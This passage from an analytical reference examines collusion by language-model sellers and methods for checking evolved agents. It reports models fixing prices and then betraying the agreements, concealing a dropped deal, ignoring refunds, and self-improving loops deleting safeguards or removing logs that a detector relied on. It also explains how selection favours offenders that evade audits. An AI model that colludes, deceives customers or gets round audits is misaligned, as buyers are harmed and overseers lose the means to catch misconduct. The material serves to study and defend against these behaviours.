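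In every pair, the model with the lower average price earned more. A firm in this market that charges six cents less than its rival sells 27% more. Lee connects this to the theory of price leadership, in which one firm keeps the price up while its followers charge slightly less and take the sales. Lee ranks the models DeepSeek, Claude, Gemini, GPT. In the market with all four, Claude finished slightly ahead of DeepSeek, with 0.16 to 0.12, although Lee writes that the same order appears there.

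Lee's models didn't evolve, but the figures suggest what selection might do with them. Suppose many owners each run two firms on the same model, and each owner shares a market with one other owner, chosen at random. The profit gains for the row model would be:

| | Other owner uses Gemini | Other owner uses DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 0.72 | 0.59 |
| DeepSeek | 0.87 | 0.24 |

If a share x of the owners uses DeepSeek, the average profit gain is 0.87 − 0.63x for DeepSeek and 0.72 − 0.13x for Gemini. These are equal at x = 0.3, so if owners copied whichever model earns more across all markets, about 30% would use DeepSeek and 70% Gemini, with an average profit gain of 0.68. If owners instead compared themselves only with the rival in their own market, DeepSeek would replace Gemini everywhere and the profit gain would fall to 0.24. Each figure is an average of only 20 runs, so the exact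 shares are imprecise, but the outcome depends on whom owners compare themselves with, as it did in the Cournot market.

### Agreements by email

Sellers that can write to one another can also make explicit agreements. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, runs Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation in which models manage competing vending machines for a simulated year. According to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 competed in a test published that summer and could email one another under pseudonyms.

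Reece (2026) quotes TechCrunch's account of a pricing agreement among three models that were each paying $1.50 for a bottle. Sol proposed that none of them sell for less than $2.15, the others agreed, and Sol immediately lowered its own price to $2.14. If 30 customers a day split evenly among three machines charging $2.15, each machine would make a daily profit of $6.50. A machine that attracted all 30 customers by charging $2.14 would make $19.20.

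Across all runs, Opus 5 broke 11 truces, Sol two and Kimi one, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. Opus 5 at one point recognised that fixing prices could violate the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, but later proposed price floors and dividing up the products. The Japanese news site TechFeed adds that Opus 5 dropped an agreement with Kimi and kept quiet about it for a week, while both of Kimi's rivals undercut it. Opus 5 also offered competitors wholesale discounts if they followed its retail prices.

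Opus 5 also ignored customer complaints that called for refunds, and TechRepublic reports that it paid customers only $8.54 over six runs. Every refund lowers the score if success is measured by the final balance.

These agents pursued profit but had not evolved, since no program copied the winners or altered their prompts between runs. A page titled *Andon Labs* quotes an instruction from an earlier test: "only the most profitable agents will be allowed to continue operating". Under such a rule, an agent benefits from earning more than its rivals, so it has a reason to propose a cartel and then betray it. If the July agents had the same instruction, it may have caused some of the broken truces.

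Earlier tests suggest that collusion also depends on the model. In February 2026, Futurism reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had formed a cartel in which the price of bottled water rose to $3. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that the newer model still joined price cartels, but less often. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) calls the later Claude Fable 5 a step back toward the earlier models, and argues that models misbehave if their training rewarded it and then rationalize it. In an Arena test of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 joined price cartels but paid every refund request, and it earned more than Opus 4.7, which paid none.

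### One prompt for two sellers

*Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (Tian, 2026) comes closer to an evolutionary experiment. Two sellers based on GPT-5.2 competed for 30 periods in each of four training markets with different demand. Each seller saw its rival's prices but not the rival's costs, sales or profits. Its basic instructions were to maximise its user's profit and to try a wide range of prices.

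Both sellers also received the same additional prompt, which was empty at first. After each round, another language model, the optimiser, read each seller's records and notes from each of the four markets, one set at a time. It revised the prompt after each set, making eight revisions per round and 24 over the three rounds. Tian instructed the optimiser to look for strategies that raise aggregate profit, but did not allow the prompt to contain specific prices or be used to pass secrets between the sellers.

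A revised prompt replaced the old one whether or not it earned more. In the terms of this reference, the procedure was guided mutation without selection, as it was for the bidders that rewrote their own strategies. These were the main additions:

| Round | Added to the shared prompt |
|---|---|
| 1 | Think in terms of the gap to the competitor's price. Test prices in steps, confirm a good one and then keep using it. Go back if sales suddenly collapse. |
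| 2 | Work out the profit per unit. If competitors' prices drift up, raise yours too and keep the gap stable. Wait for two bad results before concluding that a price is wrong. |
| 3 | Choose a position relative to the competitor, usually somewhat cheaper. Avoid identical prices and avoid being the most expensive. Stop testing higher prices after a couple of weak results. |

Total profit did not change significantly in any round, but individual sellers' profits were closer to their monopoly profits in round 3 than at baseline (p = 0.0303). If Tian compared all three later rounds with baseline, correcting for three tests would raise the p-value to about 0.09.

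The distance from monopoly profit can shrink without total profit rising, because Tian measures it for each seller separately. In the two-firm Cournot market, the monopoly profit is 1,800 per firm. If one firm earns 2,100 and the other 1,300, they are 300 and 500 away from it. If both earn 1,700, the total is still 3,400, but each is only 100 away. Tian likewise reports that the unoptimised sellers colluded only in the aggregate, and that the optimised ones had steadier prices and shared profits more evenly. The smaller distance isn't evidence that buyers paid more, though with so few markets the experiment could easily have missed a moderate rise in profits.

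Tian also tried the final prompt in four new markets and reports stable prices and better coordination there too. This shows that the prompt wasn't fitted to particular demand figures. But the new markets resembled the training markets, so the test doesn't show that the prompt would work against an unfamiliar competitor.

### Whether Tian's sellers colluded

Prices were already supracompetitive before the optimiser made any changes. In the Cournot market, either scoring firms on their joint profit or giving both firms the same variant was enough to produce the monopoly outcome. Tian's design did both, which removed the usual incentive to undercut.

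The arrangement is still realistic, because competing shops may well buy the same pricing assistant. Fish and colleagues note that OpenAI's store for customised chatbots already offered several such assistants in 2024. But in that case the supplier coordinates the sellers, so one can't conclude that competing sellers would collude on their own.

Tian reports no deviation test, so it is unclear what would have happened if one seller had cut its price. The published parts of the prompts contain no instruction to punish a rival, but the advice to keep a stable gap could have the same effect as punishment if a seller also followed its rival's prices down. Such a seller would resemble the near-copier of Dixon and colleagues, which made it unprofitable for its rival to expand. The advice to be somewhat cheaper than the competitor, however, could start a price war if both sellers followed it, because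 only one of them can be cheaper.

A simpler explanation for the steadier prices is that the sellers experimented less. The basic instructions told them to keep exploring, while the later prompts told them to stop after weak results. Less experimentation would make prices steadier even if the sellers ignored each other. One could check this by giving the final prompt to a seller without competitors, or by having the optimiser write general advice without seeing any records.

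The results therefore support the claim that an optimiser working for both sellers can make their high prices steadier and their profits more equal. They do not establish whether the sellers themselves learned to collude.

### Rival optimisers

A better test would give each seller its own prompt and its own optimiser. The optimiser would see only what its seller sees and would keep a revision only if that seller's profit rose. Combining this with Tian's design gives four experiments:

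| | Optimisers raise their own seller's profit | Optimisers raise joint profit |
|---|---|---|
| Separate prompts | Can competing sellers reach collusion by themselves? | Is a common goal enough without a common prompt? |
| One shared prompt | Is a common prompt enough without a common goal? | Tian's experiment |

With one shared prompt, the two goals should produce much the same result if the sellers are alike, because any change affects both equally. The important comparison is with the upper left cell, where a fall in prices towards the Nash level would mean that the high prices in Tian's design depend on what the sellers have in common. If prices there stayed high, the next step would be to stop the revisions, force one seller to cut its price and see how the other reacts.

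The dispute over Q-learning showed that even a strong reaction would not be enough. A fresh optimiser should also search for the best way to exploit a seller whose prompt no longer changes. Pairing sellers from different runs would show whether they had learned a general way to coordinate or had only adapted to each other.

### Training, instruction and selection

An experimenter can measure how much each source contributes by varying it while holding the other two fixed. Lee's single-model markets varied the model, with the same instruction and no selection, and the average profit gain ranged from −0.15 to 0.79 across models. These results don't show which part of the models' training caused the differences. Fish and colleagues consider it plausible that models learn collusive pricing from published writing on antitrust, but nobody can yet trace such behaviour to particular documents.

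Fish and colleagues tested two wordings of the instruction on the same model, with no selection. The wordings differed by one sentence, but one led to moderately high prices and the other to near-monopoly profits. The instruction doesn't have to mention rivals or cooperation to have this effect, so a deployer could choose the more collusive wording by accident.

None of the experiments described here is a comparable test of selection. Such a test would need a neutral control like the one in the arithmetic market. Suppose the founding prompt has a profit gain of 0.50, prompts in the neutral control reach 0.65, and prompts selected on profit reach 0.70. The estimated effect of selection is then about 0.05, and the other 0.15 or so of the rise is mutation bias. Without the control, the whole rise of 0.20 would seem to come from selection.

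Such a bias is likely when a language model does the rewriting, because it may already associate good pricing with stability and matching competitors. The model's training then affects the result twice, through the sellers and through the prompts written for them. Using one company's model for the sellers and another's for the rewriting would help separate the two effects.

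## Checks built into the optimisation

The deployer or researcher who runs an evolutionary loop decides what counts towards the score, which variants may trade, what a copy inherits and how long a trial lasts. Each of these settings can limit deception or collusion, and an economist would probably start by imposing a fine for such behaviour.

### When a large fine is not enough

Suppose misleading buyers adds 6 to a variant's profit each round, and an audit catches an offender in 5% of rounds. A fine of F costs an offender 0.05F per round on average, which exceeds the gain of 6 when F is above 120. With a fine of 200, an offender earns 4 less per round on average than an honest variant.

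That average matters little if the loop selects after a single round. Suppose 20 variants earn the same apart from the gain and the fine, and the loop fills the next round with four copies of each of the top five. A lone offender has a 95% chance of escaping the audit, and if it does, it ranks first and has four copies in the next round. If all four escape as well, they take four of the top five places and have 16 copies in the round after that. Once ten variants offend, nine or ten of them escape in a typical round, and honest variants almost never reach the top five. Raising the fine doesn't help, because any fine above 6 already puts a caught offender behind every honest variant.

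A longer trial does help. Suppose the loop compares total profit over n rounds, and a single fine exceeds everything an offender can gain in that time. A lone offender then leaves four copies if it avoids a fine throughout the trial, which has probability 0.95ⁿ, and none otherwise. The average is 4 · 0.95ⁿ copies, which falls below 1 at 28 rounds. Rare deception therefore tends to die out if trials last 28 rounds and the fine is above 28 · 6 = 168.

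With a smaller fine, an offender can pay out of its earlier gains. The table gives the chance that it is still ahead of the honest variants:

| Rounds before the comparison | Fine of 130 | Fine of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 95% |
| 28 | 59% | 24% |
| 100 | 44% | 0.6% |

Deception spreads from a lone offender if this chance is above 25%. With a fine of 130, the chance is still about 31% after 1,000 rounds, even though offenders lose money on average. Even a 28-round trial would be longer than the entire arithmetic experiment of Pilgrim and colleagues.

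The operator can instead exclude an offender's whole lineage when the audit catches one member. Larger lineages are then more likely to be excluded: the chance each round is 19% for a lineage of four and 64% for a lineage of 20. The lineage in the example, which grows from one to four to 16 members and then fills the market, has a 0.95²¹, or about 34%, chance of doing so without being excluded. If it is excluded after that, there are no other agents left to copy, so the operator needs stored prompts from earlier rounds.

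### Hard limits

A variant can still profit from an offence that earns more than the fine. A hard limit removes offending variants before the loop scores them, so their potential profit doesn't affect selection.

Fines work better than removal for faults that are tolerable in small numbers. In the arithmetic market that fined errors, removing agents after one error would have eliminated about 63% of them in the first round, including some whose descendants might have done well. The fine still removed agents that kept making errors, because three wrong answers in a row bankrupted a new agent.

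A hard limit requires a check that can recognise the problem in advance. For agents that write their own software tools, *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) proposes scanning each new tool for vulnerabilities before the agent may keep it. A language model would check the tool again whenever the agent reused it in a new setting. *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (2026) proposes a series of checks for robots that modify themselves. A robot could adopt a change only if it was small, left protected safety skills no worse and matched the operator's intent.

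A check can keep a deceptive prompt from spreading without stopping every copy. If the prompt would otherwise leave four copies, the check has to stop more than three quarters of them.

Model suppliers can impose hard limits too. When El and Zou tried to train one of OpenAI's models on election messages, the company's service rejected the job. They found no comparable restriction on training for sales or social media engagement. The limit applied only to OpenAI's service, and El and Zou trained two openly available models on the same kind of election content.

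### Limits on what variants inherit

An operator can also restrict what the altering step may write. Tian kept specific prices, unusual characters and secret messages out of the sellers' shared prompt, but their prices still became steadier. A prompt can advise sellers to keep a stable gap to the competitor's price without including any numbers.

Tian banned numbers so that the advice would carry over to other markets, and the ban may even have helped the optimiser find rules that worked in all of them. No experiment ran without the limits, so nobody knows what they prevented. A limit meant to prevent coordination would have to restrict how a seller responds to its rival, however the prompt is worded.

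Restricting the form of a strategy can prevent some bad solutions. Phelps and colleagues evolved buyers, sellers and an auctioneer for a simulated electricity market. At first, each trader's private value for electricity was the same in every game. If a buyer's value is 20 and a seller's is 10, an auctioneer can learn to set the price at 15 every time instead of calculating the midpoint of their offers. The traders also sometimes bid at a loss, and the auctioneer's attempts to compensate kept the traders from learning better strategies.

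Phelps and colleagues responded by drawing new private values for each game and allowing only simple linear pricing rules. The market's share of the possible gains from trade fell from an average of 94.5% to about 86%, partly because the earlier figure reflected a fit to one set of values. However, the auctioneer's rules now depended on the traders' offers. Because both changes were made together, the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed.

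### Instructions to be truthful

El and Zou told their models to stay faithful to the source text, yet misrepresentation in sales pitches rose slightly after training. The instruction didn't prevent the rise, but it may still have had some effect. It was present both before and after training, so measuring its effect would require another group of models trained without it.

Ying and colleagues advised some of their bidders to be honest, including the warning "Do not lie, as being caught will ruin your reputation". But the auditor's findings never reached the client, and the bidders' standing instructions still allowed them to misrepresent themselves. Even so, Gemini lied in about 40% of its turns after this advice, compared with 82% in the neutral group. Qwen decided to stop deceiving in 90% of cases, while Kimi did so in 60% and still chose deception in 30%. Advice to be honest can therefore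 reduce lying considerably, but much of it remains. The advice might work better if nothing else in the prompt contradicted it.

In an evolutionary loop, an instruction to be honest may also disappear. Pilgrim and colleagues' mutation instruction explicitly allowed the model to "add or remove constraints". If each rewrite has a 5% chance of dropping a sentence about honesty, only 28% of lineages still contain it after 25 rewrites, even if honesty has no effect on sales. If honesty reduces sales, selection removes the sentence faster. The operator can prevent this by keeping the sentence outside the part of the prompt that mutates.

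### How a loop loses its safeguards

In *Masked Erosion*, Liu and Long (2026) tested how well such protections survive in agents that improve themselves. The self-improvement loop could edit the written instructions around the agents' models, but not the models themselves. An acceptance gate compared each edited version with its parent on a batch of tasks, usually 40, to determine which to keep.

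In one setting, an assistant's notes contained another user's working password, and four written safeguards discouraged the assistant from using it. Two of these were each enough to prevent nearly all misuse, so deleting one of the two caused almost no visible harm. In a second setting, similar safeguards protected files that were still in use.

About one task in ten contained such a trap, so a batch had about four. As long as misuse occurs in at most 5% of traps, the chance of seeing any in a batch of four is at most 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19%. The gate's outcome then depends almost entirely on how many ordinary tasks the agent completes.

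In most of the 411 loops, the program proposed deleting one safeguard in each of eight generations. The table shows how many loops ended up with misuse above 5% at some point when DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash was the agent:

| Setting | Gate accepts any improvement | Gate accepts only significant improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Passwords, deletions bring little gain | 5 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| Files, safeguards cost nothing | 5 of 12 | 2 of 12 |
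| Files, safeguards block many ordinary tasks | 11 of 12 | 7 of 12 |

Requiring statistical significance protects safeguards from deletion by luck, but not when deletion really improves the score. Larger batches can then make matters worse. Let deleting a safeguard raise the share of completed tasks by g, and let the difference between the two versions vary across tasks with standard deviation σ. With n tasks and a 5% significance level, the gate accepts the deletion with a probability of roughly

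Φ(g√n/σ − 1.64)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For g = 0.15 and σ = 0.5, this is 38% with 20 tasks, 60% with 40 and 95% with 120. The exact test that So and colleagues used is stricter in small batches. When one safeguard reduced task success by 15 percentage points, all six loops with 20-task batches stayed protected, and all six with 40-task batches lost protection.

The same would apply to a safeguard in a sales prompt, such as an honesty rule. If the rule reduces sales, a loop that measures profit more accurately will more reliably detect that deleting the rule raises profit.

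Checking directly for harm helped only partly. One gate rejected any version that caused new harm in its batch, but it accepted three deletions in a row. The final version misused passwords in 2.5% of runs with the original model and 57.5% with Qwen3-30B, a weaker model. A deployer who switched to a cheaper model without repeating the tests would run into this problem.

Two measures preserved the spare safeguards: restoring the safety text after every edit, and testing each new version with its safeguards removed one at a time. But keeping the wording intact is not always enough. In three runs of GEPA, the prompt optimiser described earlier, every safety rule survived word for word, but two of the final versions still misused passwords when run on a weaker model.

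These loops had no market, and they proposed a deletion every generation, which is harsher than ordinary mutation. Also, only 113 of the 177 predictions that So and colleagues registered in advance were correct. The basic result is still easy to understand, because a test of current behaviour can't reveal the loss of a spare safeguard.

### Tests outside the training market

An operator should test evolved agents on situations that played no part in their selection, because tests on the training tasks alone could easily miss unsafe changes in behaviour. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) compared agents' responses to harmful requests before and after they built up experience on separate, harmless web and household tasks. *A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents* (2026) reports that experience from harmless tasks alone can make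 agents easier to misuse later. It also describes a separate case in which an agent's rate of unsafe task completion rose from 39.5% to 55.3%.

For sellers, this means new products, different demand, different underlying models and, unlike in Tian's test, unfamiliar opponents. Phelps and colleagues warn that coevolving populations can "collude" in a broader sense than fixing prices. Members of different populations make moves that give one another high scores, and both populations stop improving. They considered testing current variants against opponents saved from earlier generations, which could expose sellers that do well only with their usual partners.

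A neutral control, in which chance alone picks the parents, shows where to intervene. If deception still rises, the operator should change the mutation instruction, because a fine would leave the source of new deceptive prompts in place. To test their gate in a similar way, So and colleagues proposed edits that changed nothing. The gate that accepted any improvement approved 36% of these edits, compared with 63% of deletions hidden by another safeguard, so luck can account for more than half of its approvals of those deletions.

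### Approval, records and rollback

A person can also approve each prompt before the loop copies it. The arithmetic market that charged for tokens produced few enough new prompts per round for a person to read, and a reviewer who wanted correct answers would have had good reason to reject those that banned reasoning.

Other changes are harder to spot. Tian's evolved prompts read like ordinary business advice. When So and colleagues let a language model freely rewrite instructions in a loop, it seldom deleted a safeguard and more often weakened the checks inside it. On their own, the rewritten safeguards let through 19 percentage points more harm than the originals. A reader who only checked that each rule was still there would have approved them. Approval works better if the reader sees the old and new wording side by side, along with test results.

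*A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents* calls it an open question whether a loop can stay safe over many cycles without any human input. With thousands of new prompts a day, nobody could read them all, so the operator would have to choose a sample.

Lineage records let an operator act on a problem found late. With records like those of Pilgrim and colleagues, an operator who notices deceptive pitches in round 20 can trace them to the rewrite that introduced them, remove every descendant of that rewrite and restore the version before it. Removing every descendant of the founder instead could remove far too many agents. In most runs of the token market, it would have removed all of them.

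Rollback restores the earlier prompts but leaves in place the conditions that changed them. Token use fell in all ten runs of the token market, so restarting one from its original prompts under the same payment rule would very likely produce terse agents again. The operator also has to change the score, the mutation instruction or the limits. When the loop has altered the model itself, *Your Agent May Misevolve* suggests a short round of safety training. It found that safety can decline even when the data a model generates for its own training contains nothing harmful, so filtering that data would not be enough.

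### Selecting on the audit

Any check that affects which variants the loop copies also favours variants that merely pass the check. Imagine a large population with 100 deceptive sellers. The audit removes 90% of the 95 whose claims are plainly false, but only 10% of the five whose claims are vague enough to confuse it. Each deceptive seller that remains leaves two copies:

| Generation | Plain offenders | Evasive offenders | All offenders | Caught by the audit |
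|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95 | 5 | 100 | 86 |
| 1 | 19 | 9 | 28 | 18 |
| 2 | 4 | 16 | 20 | 5 |
| 3 | 1 | 29 | 30 | 4 |

Between generations 2 and 3, the number of offenders rises, but the audit catches fewer of them. Two generations later, there are about 95 offenders and the audit catches fewer than ten. This can happen without any seller knowing about the audit.

Real audits may miss enough bad behaviour to matter. When El and Zou compared their automated checks with human judgments on small samples, the check for misrepresentation missed two of ten cases and the one for unsafe encouragement missed four of ten. They suggest using such checks during training to suppress bad behaviour, but warn that individual checks can't catch every kind. An optimisation loop can also damage the check itself. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a program that rewrites its own code, removed the logging that its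 detector of made-up results relied on, as So and colleagues recount.

Some audits should therefore stay outside the score and out of reach of anything the loop can edit. They should also use a different method from the audits in the score, since a copy would miss the same offenders. The auditor in Ying and colleagues' experiment had no influence on who won, so the bidders' revisions could not have been a response to its verdicts. An outside audit gradually loses this advantage if the operator restarts the loop whenever the audit finds a problem and stops once it finds none. Repeated restarts also select on the audit, though more slowly, so the operator needs new audits from time to time.

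An imperfect audit is still useful. Without the audit in the example, there would be 800 offenders after three generations instead of 30. A second check that caught 60% of the evasive offenders would cut their growth factor per generation from 1.8 to 2 · 0.9 · 0.4 = 0.72, and they would die out. In general, an offence spreads only if the number of copies an undetected offender leaves, multiplied by its chance of passing every check, is greater than 1.

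Checks that are hard to fool further limit the ways agents can profit from deception. Auditors can buy products at random and compare them with the sellers' claims. A seller that can't tell auditors from other customers can then pass reliably only by giving every customer what it promised, so deception brings no extra profit.

Several checks are stronger than one only if they fail in different circumstances. The overlapping safeguards in *Masked Erosion* all depended on the agent's model following written rules, so a weaker model could ignore several at once. Audits that all use the same language model could likewise miss the same violations, and selection would favour the sellers that happened to commit them.

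## Checks in the market and in law

Competition authorities and platforms usually can't control how deployers score or copy their agents, but they can change the market around the agents, for example by making collusion less profitable or bringing in new sellers. They can also punish the firms responsible. How well these measures work on agents that already collude depends on what keeps them colluding.

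### Collusion after the reward has gone

*Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) tested several remedies on pairs of language-model agents that had already begun to collude. In each episode, both agents checked a piece of code and then judged whether their partner had reached the right answer. The rules let an agent accept its partner's work only after seeing the complete log, but messages were limited to 200 characters and the logs were thousands of characters long, so an agent that followed the rules had to reject everything. Each agent earned 10 points if its verdict on its partner was right and another 10 if its partner's verdict on it was right. Accepting usually earned more points than rejecting, and Cahyono counted a pair as colluding when both agents accepted despite the rule.

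Once a pair had done so twice, Cahyono saved its history and continued it under different conditions, with 15 histories per model. The table gives the share of later episodes in which both agents accepted:

| Change | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops, agents not told | 78% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops, agents told | 56% | 100% | 97% |
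| 10-point fine for each acceptance | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| Same fine, with a message naming the violation | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| Reward stops, one agent replaced | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Reward stops, both memories wiped | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Pairs that had never received a reward never colluded, so the reward started the collusion, which could then continue without it. Whether collusion persisted also depended on the task. When GPT-6-Luna searched databases instead of checking code, telling it that the reward had stopped cut collusion to one episode in 25.

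The fine without a message had no statistically significant effect, but it was small, and a larger one might have worked. If the partner's work is correct with probability p, accepting it earns 10p points and rejecting it earns 10(1 − p). At p = 0.95, accepting is better by 9 points without the fine and worse by only 1 point with it, and the agents had just four episodes to notice the difference.

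Replacing one agent ended the pair's collusion because the newcomer always rejected. The agent that stayed still accepted in 73% (GPT-6-Luna), 99% (DeepSeek) and 56% (Gemini) of its verdicts. When the reward continued, collusion returned within five episodes in 15 of 30 runs for GPT-6-Luna and 13 of 15 for Gemini. Pairs of fresh agents colluded in 2 of 15 runs for GPT-6-Luna and 4 of 15 for Gemini. DeepSeek pairs always colluded, with or without an experienced agent. Collusion also returned in 69 of 90 runs where the newcomer was a different model.

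Wiping only part of the agents' memory did not reliably stop collusion. Without their past messages, GPT-6-Luna stopped colluding, Gemini colluded in 45% of episodes and DeepSeek colluded as before. Fixing the cause of the collusion worked better. When Cahyono let the agents send complete logs and planted faults in one agent's work, former colluders accepted only 2 of 135 faulty pieces.

These results are weaker evidence about pricing than the word "collusion" suggests. An agent in this task earned points for a correct verdict whatever its partner decided, so neither had to trust or threaten the other. The habit carried no penalty after the reward stopped, whereas a seller that shows restraint loses profit when a newcomer undercuts it. In the two-firm Cournot market, a firm that keeps producing 30 units while a newcomer produces 45 earns 1,350 instead of 1,800, and selection on profit would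 work against it.

Cahyono also tried the pricing market of Fish and colleagues. Replacing one of two colluding sellers took prices out of the collusive range in 21 of 30 periods. But the replacement had raised prices, because fresh sellers opened above the monopoly price, so Cahyono doesn't treat this as a usable test. The case for wiping a colluding seller's memory therefore rests on analogy. A wipe would also leave any habit the seller inherited through an evolved system prompt.

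### Sellers that differ from one another

*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language-model sellers still keep prices high when they differ from each other. The experiments used a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model, in the same price-setting market, with ten runs per condition. Two patient sellers settled at an average price of 1.80, 22% above the Nash price of 1.47.

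Differences in goals and information reduced this markup. It was 10% when one seller pursued only current profit, and 7% when one seller had no access to its rival's past prices. Differences in model size hardly mattered. Two patient sellers, one with 14 billion parameters and the other with 32 billion, still charged 21% above the Nash price. This fits Lee's markets, where mixing models didn't reliably lower profits.

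Keppo and colleagues also report that pairing a language model with a Q-learning seller disrupts collusion entirely, because prices never settled. But when the Q-learning seller kept learning, the price was 8% above the Nash equilibrium price, slightly more than in the markets with unequal information. The 8% is based on the lower of the two prices in the last period, so the average buyer may have paid more.

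Their figures for larger markets need a correction. Keppo and colleagues compare all prices with the Nash price for two sellers, but the Nash price falls as sellers join. Recalculating it from their demand formula gives:

| Sellers | Price | Nash price for that number | Reported markup | Corrected markup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.80 | 1.47 | 22% | 22% |
| 3 | 2.00 | 1.37 | 36% | 46% |
| 4 | 1.63 | 1.33 | 11% | 23% |
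| 5 | 1.51 | 1.31 | 3% | 15% |

Three sellers charged the full monopoly price for a market of that size. Prices were lower with four or five sellers, but even five charged well above the competitive benchmark.

Collusion was harder to disrupt with a more capable model. Two patient sellers based on OpenAI's GPT-5-mini charged 57% above the Nash equilibrium price, which is more than the monopoly price. The markup was still 36% when the sellers differed in patience and 42% when they differed in information. Each of these conditions had only five runs.

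Telling the GPT-5-mini sellers to avoid collusion had a much larger effect. Two patient sellers then charged about 1.04, barely above their unit cost of 1. At that price each would earn roughly a tenth of its Nash profit, so selection on profit would quickly remove the instruction from an evolving prompt.

### New sellers, slower prices and hidden prices

A new seller can lower prices even if nobody detects the collusion. Suppose two colluders in the Cournot market keep producing 30 units each and a third firm enters. Its best output is (120 − 60)/2 = 30 units, so the margin falls from 60 to 30 and each firm earns 900. The third firm will enter only if its fixed costs are below 900 a round, which is why barriers to entry protect collusion.

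*Collusion in Algorithmic Pricing* (Löfström, Ralsmark and Johansson, 2021), a report commissioned by the Swedish Competition Authority, simulated the threat of entry by changing the reward of two Q-learning sellers. The higher the sellers' profits, the more weight the reward gave to what they would earn with an additional competitor. The profit gain was between 0.40 and 0.52, compared with 0.62 for similar sellers without the threat.

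No competitor entered, so the experiment shows what happens when a programmer makes sellers anticipate entry. Agents selected on realised profit would face this pressure only if new firms entered. The experiment also can't show whether an aggressive entrant is a stronger deterrent, because the report's text and formula are inconsistent about which end of the scale means aggressive.

In another simulation by Löfström and colleagues, one seller could change its price at every step and the other only every four to six steps. Average prices were still about halfway between the Nash and monopoly levels, as they were with two equally fast sellers. But the fast seller charged much less than the slow one and took all of the profit above the Nash level.

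A speed limit on the whole market would instead delay every response to undercutting. In the Cournot market, undercutting gains a firm 225 a round until its rival responds and costs it 200 a round afterwards. For a firm that discounts profits by 10% a year, undercutting pays only if the rival can't respond for almost seven years, so no realistic speed limit would make it profitable.

For evolved agents, the length of a trial matters instead. If a rival takes ten rounds to respond to a price cut, the firm that undercuts stays ahead of a steady colluder for 21 rounds, and a selection loop that compares the two sooner will copy the undercutter. Slow price changes and frequent selection could therefore undermine tacit collusion together, but Löfström and colleagues slowed price changes for only one seller, so their simulation doesn't test this.

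The case for hiding prices from sellers is weak. Keppo and colleagues lowered prices by hiding them from one seller, but Schlechtinger and colleagues found no significant change when they hid rivals' prices from every seller. Löfström and colleagues describe simulations by Karsten Hansen and others in which algorithms that ignored rivals' prices still charged high prices, as long as their own profit figures weren't too noisy. Prices are also hard to hide from sellers, because buyers need to compare them and sellers can read whatever buyers can.

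### Steering buyers to cheaper sellers

A platform can give sellers a reason to compete by showing buyers only the cheapest offers. Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest (2020), in *Platform Design when Sellers Use Pricing Algorithms*, analyse this policy in a market where products differ, so buyers lose some choice when the platform hides one. With two sellers and the demand figures used by Calvano and colleagues, their formulas give these prices, with the average benefit to a potential buyer in brackets:

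| | Both products shown | Only the cheaper product shown |
|---|---|---|
| Sellers compete | 1.47 (0.72) | 1.00 (1.00) |
| Sellers collude fully | 1.92 (0.33) | 1.80 (0.29) |

When a platform hides a product, competing sellers cut their prices to cost in order to be shown. Colluding sellers also lower their prices, but not by enough to make up for the missing product, so buyers are worse off. Johnson and colleagues prove that under full collusion this is true however many products the platform hides.

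Collusion can also survive the policy. Let n sellers charge the same monopoly price, with the platform showing one of them at random. Each earns an average of 1/n of the monopoly profit per period. A seller that undercuts slightly earns all of it once and nothing after that, because the others respond by pricing at cost. Colluding is at least as profitable if

(1/n) · 1/(1 − δ) ≥ 1

which means that δ must be at least 1 − 1/n. For two sellers this is 0.5, far below the 0.95 that is common in simulations.

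Johnson and colleagues therefore designed a second policy that protects a seller after it cuts its price. The platform keeps sending the seller extra buyers in later periods unless it raises its price again or a rival undercuts it by more than a set amount. This makes it hard for rivals to punish the cut, and in theory even very patient sellers cannot sustain full collusion. In experiments with Q-learning sellers, the simple policy sometimes raised the benefit to buyers by more than 35% and sometimes reduced it, while the second policy sometimes raised it by more than 75%. In the published version, Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest (2023) conclude that a platform may need to take past behaviour into account and treat sellers unequally to achieve such gains.

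But a platform that takes a commission on sales has a direct incentive to keep prices high, as *Rule-Based Pricing Algorithms and Market Outcomes* (2026) points out. Companies that sell pricing software also benefit when their customers avoid price wars. *Algorithmic Collusion or Competition* (2023) finds that the objective of a platform's recommender system strongly affects prices, and notes that outside regulators often can't see how the system works. Steering by price alone could also reward sellers who lower quality to cut prices, if buyers can't check the quality.

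### Auditing prices from outside

An authority that can't inspect a pricing agent can still examine the prices it has set. Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, propose testing whether a seller passed up profitable changes. The measure, *calibrated regret*, groups rounds by the price the seller charged. For each group, it finds the one alternative price that would have earned the most in those same rounds:

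regret = (1/T) · Σ_p max_p′ Σ_(t: p_t = p) [u_t(p′) − u_t(p)]

Here T is the number of rounds, p_t is the price charged in round t, and u_t(p) is the profit price p would have earned in that round, given what the rivals did. A seller passes if its regret is close to zero. In the Cournot market, where the test uses quantities instead of prices, each firm has a regret of 225 per round at the monopoly outcome and zero at the Nash outcome.

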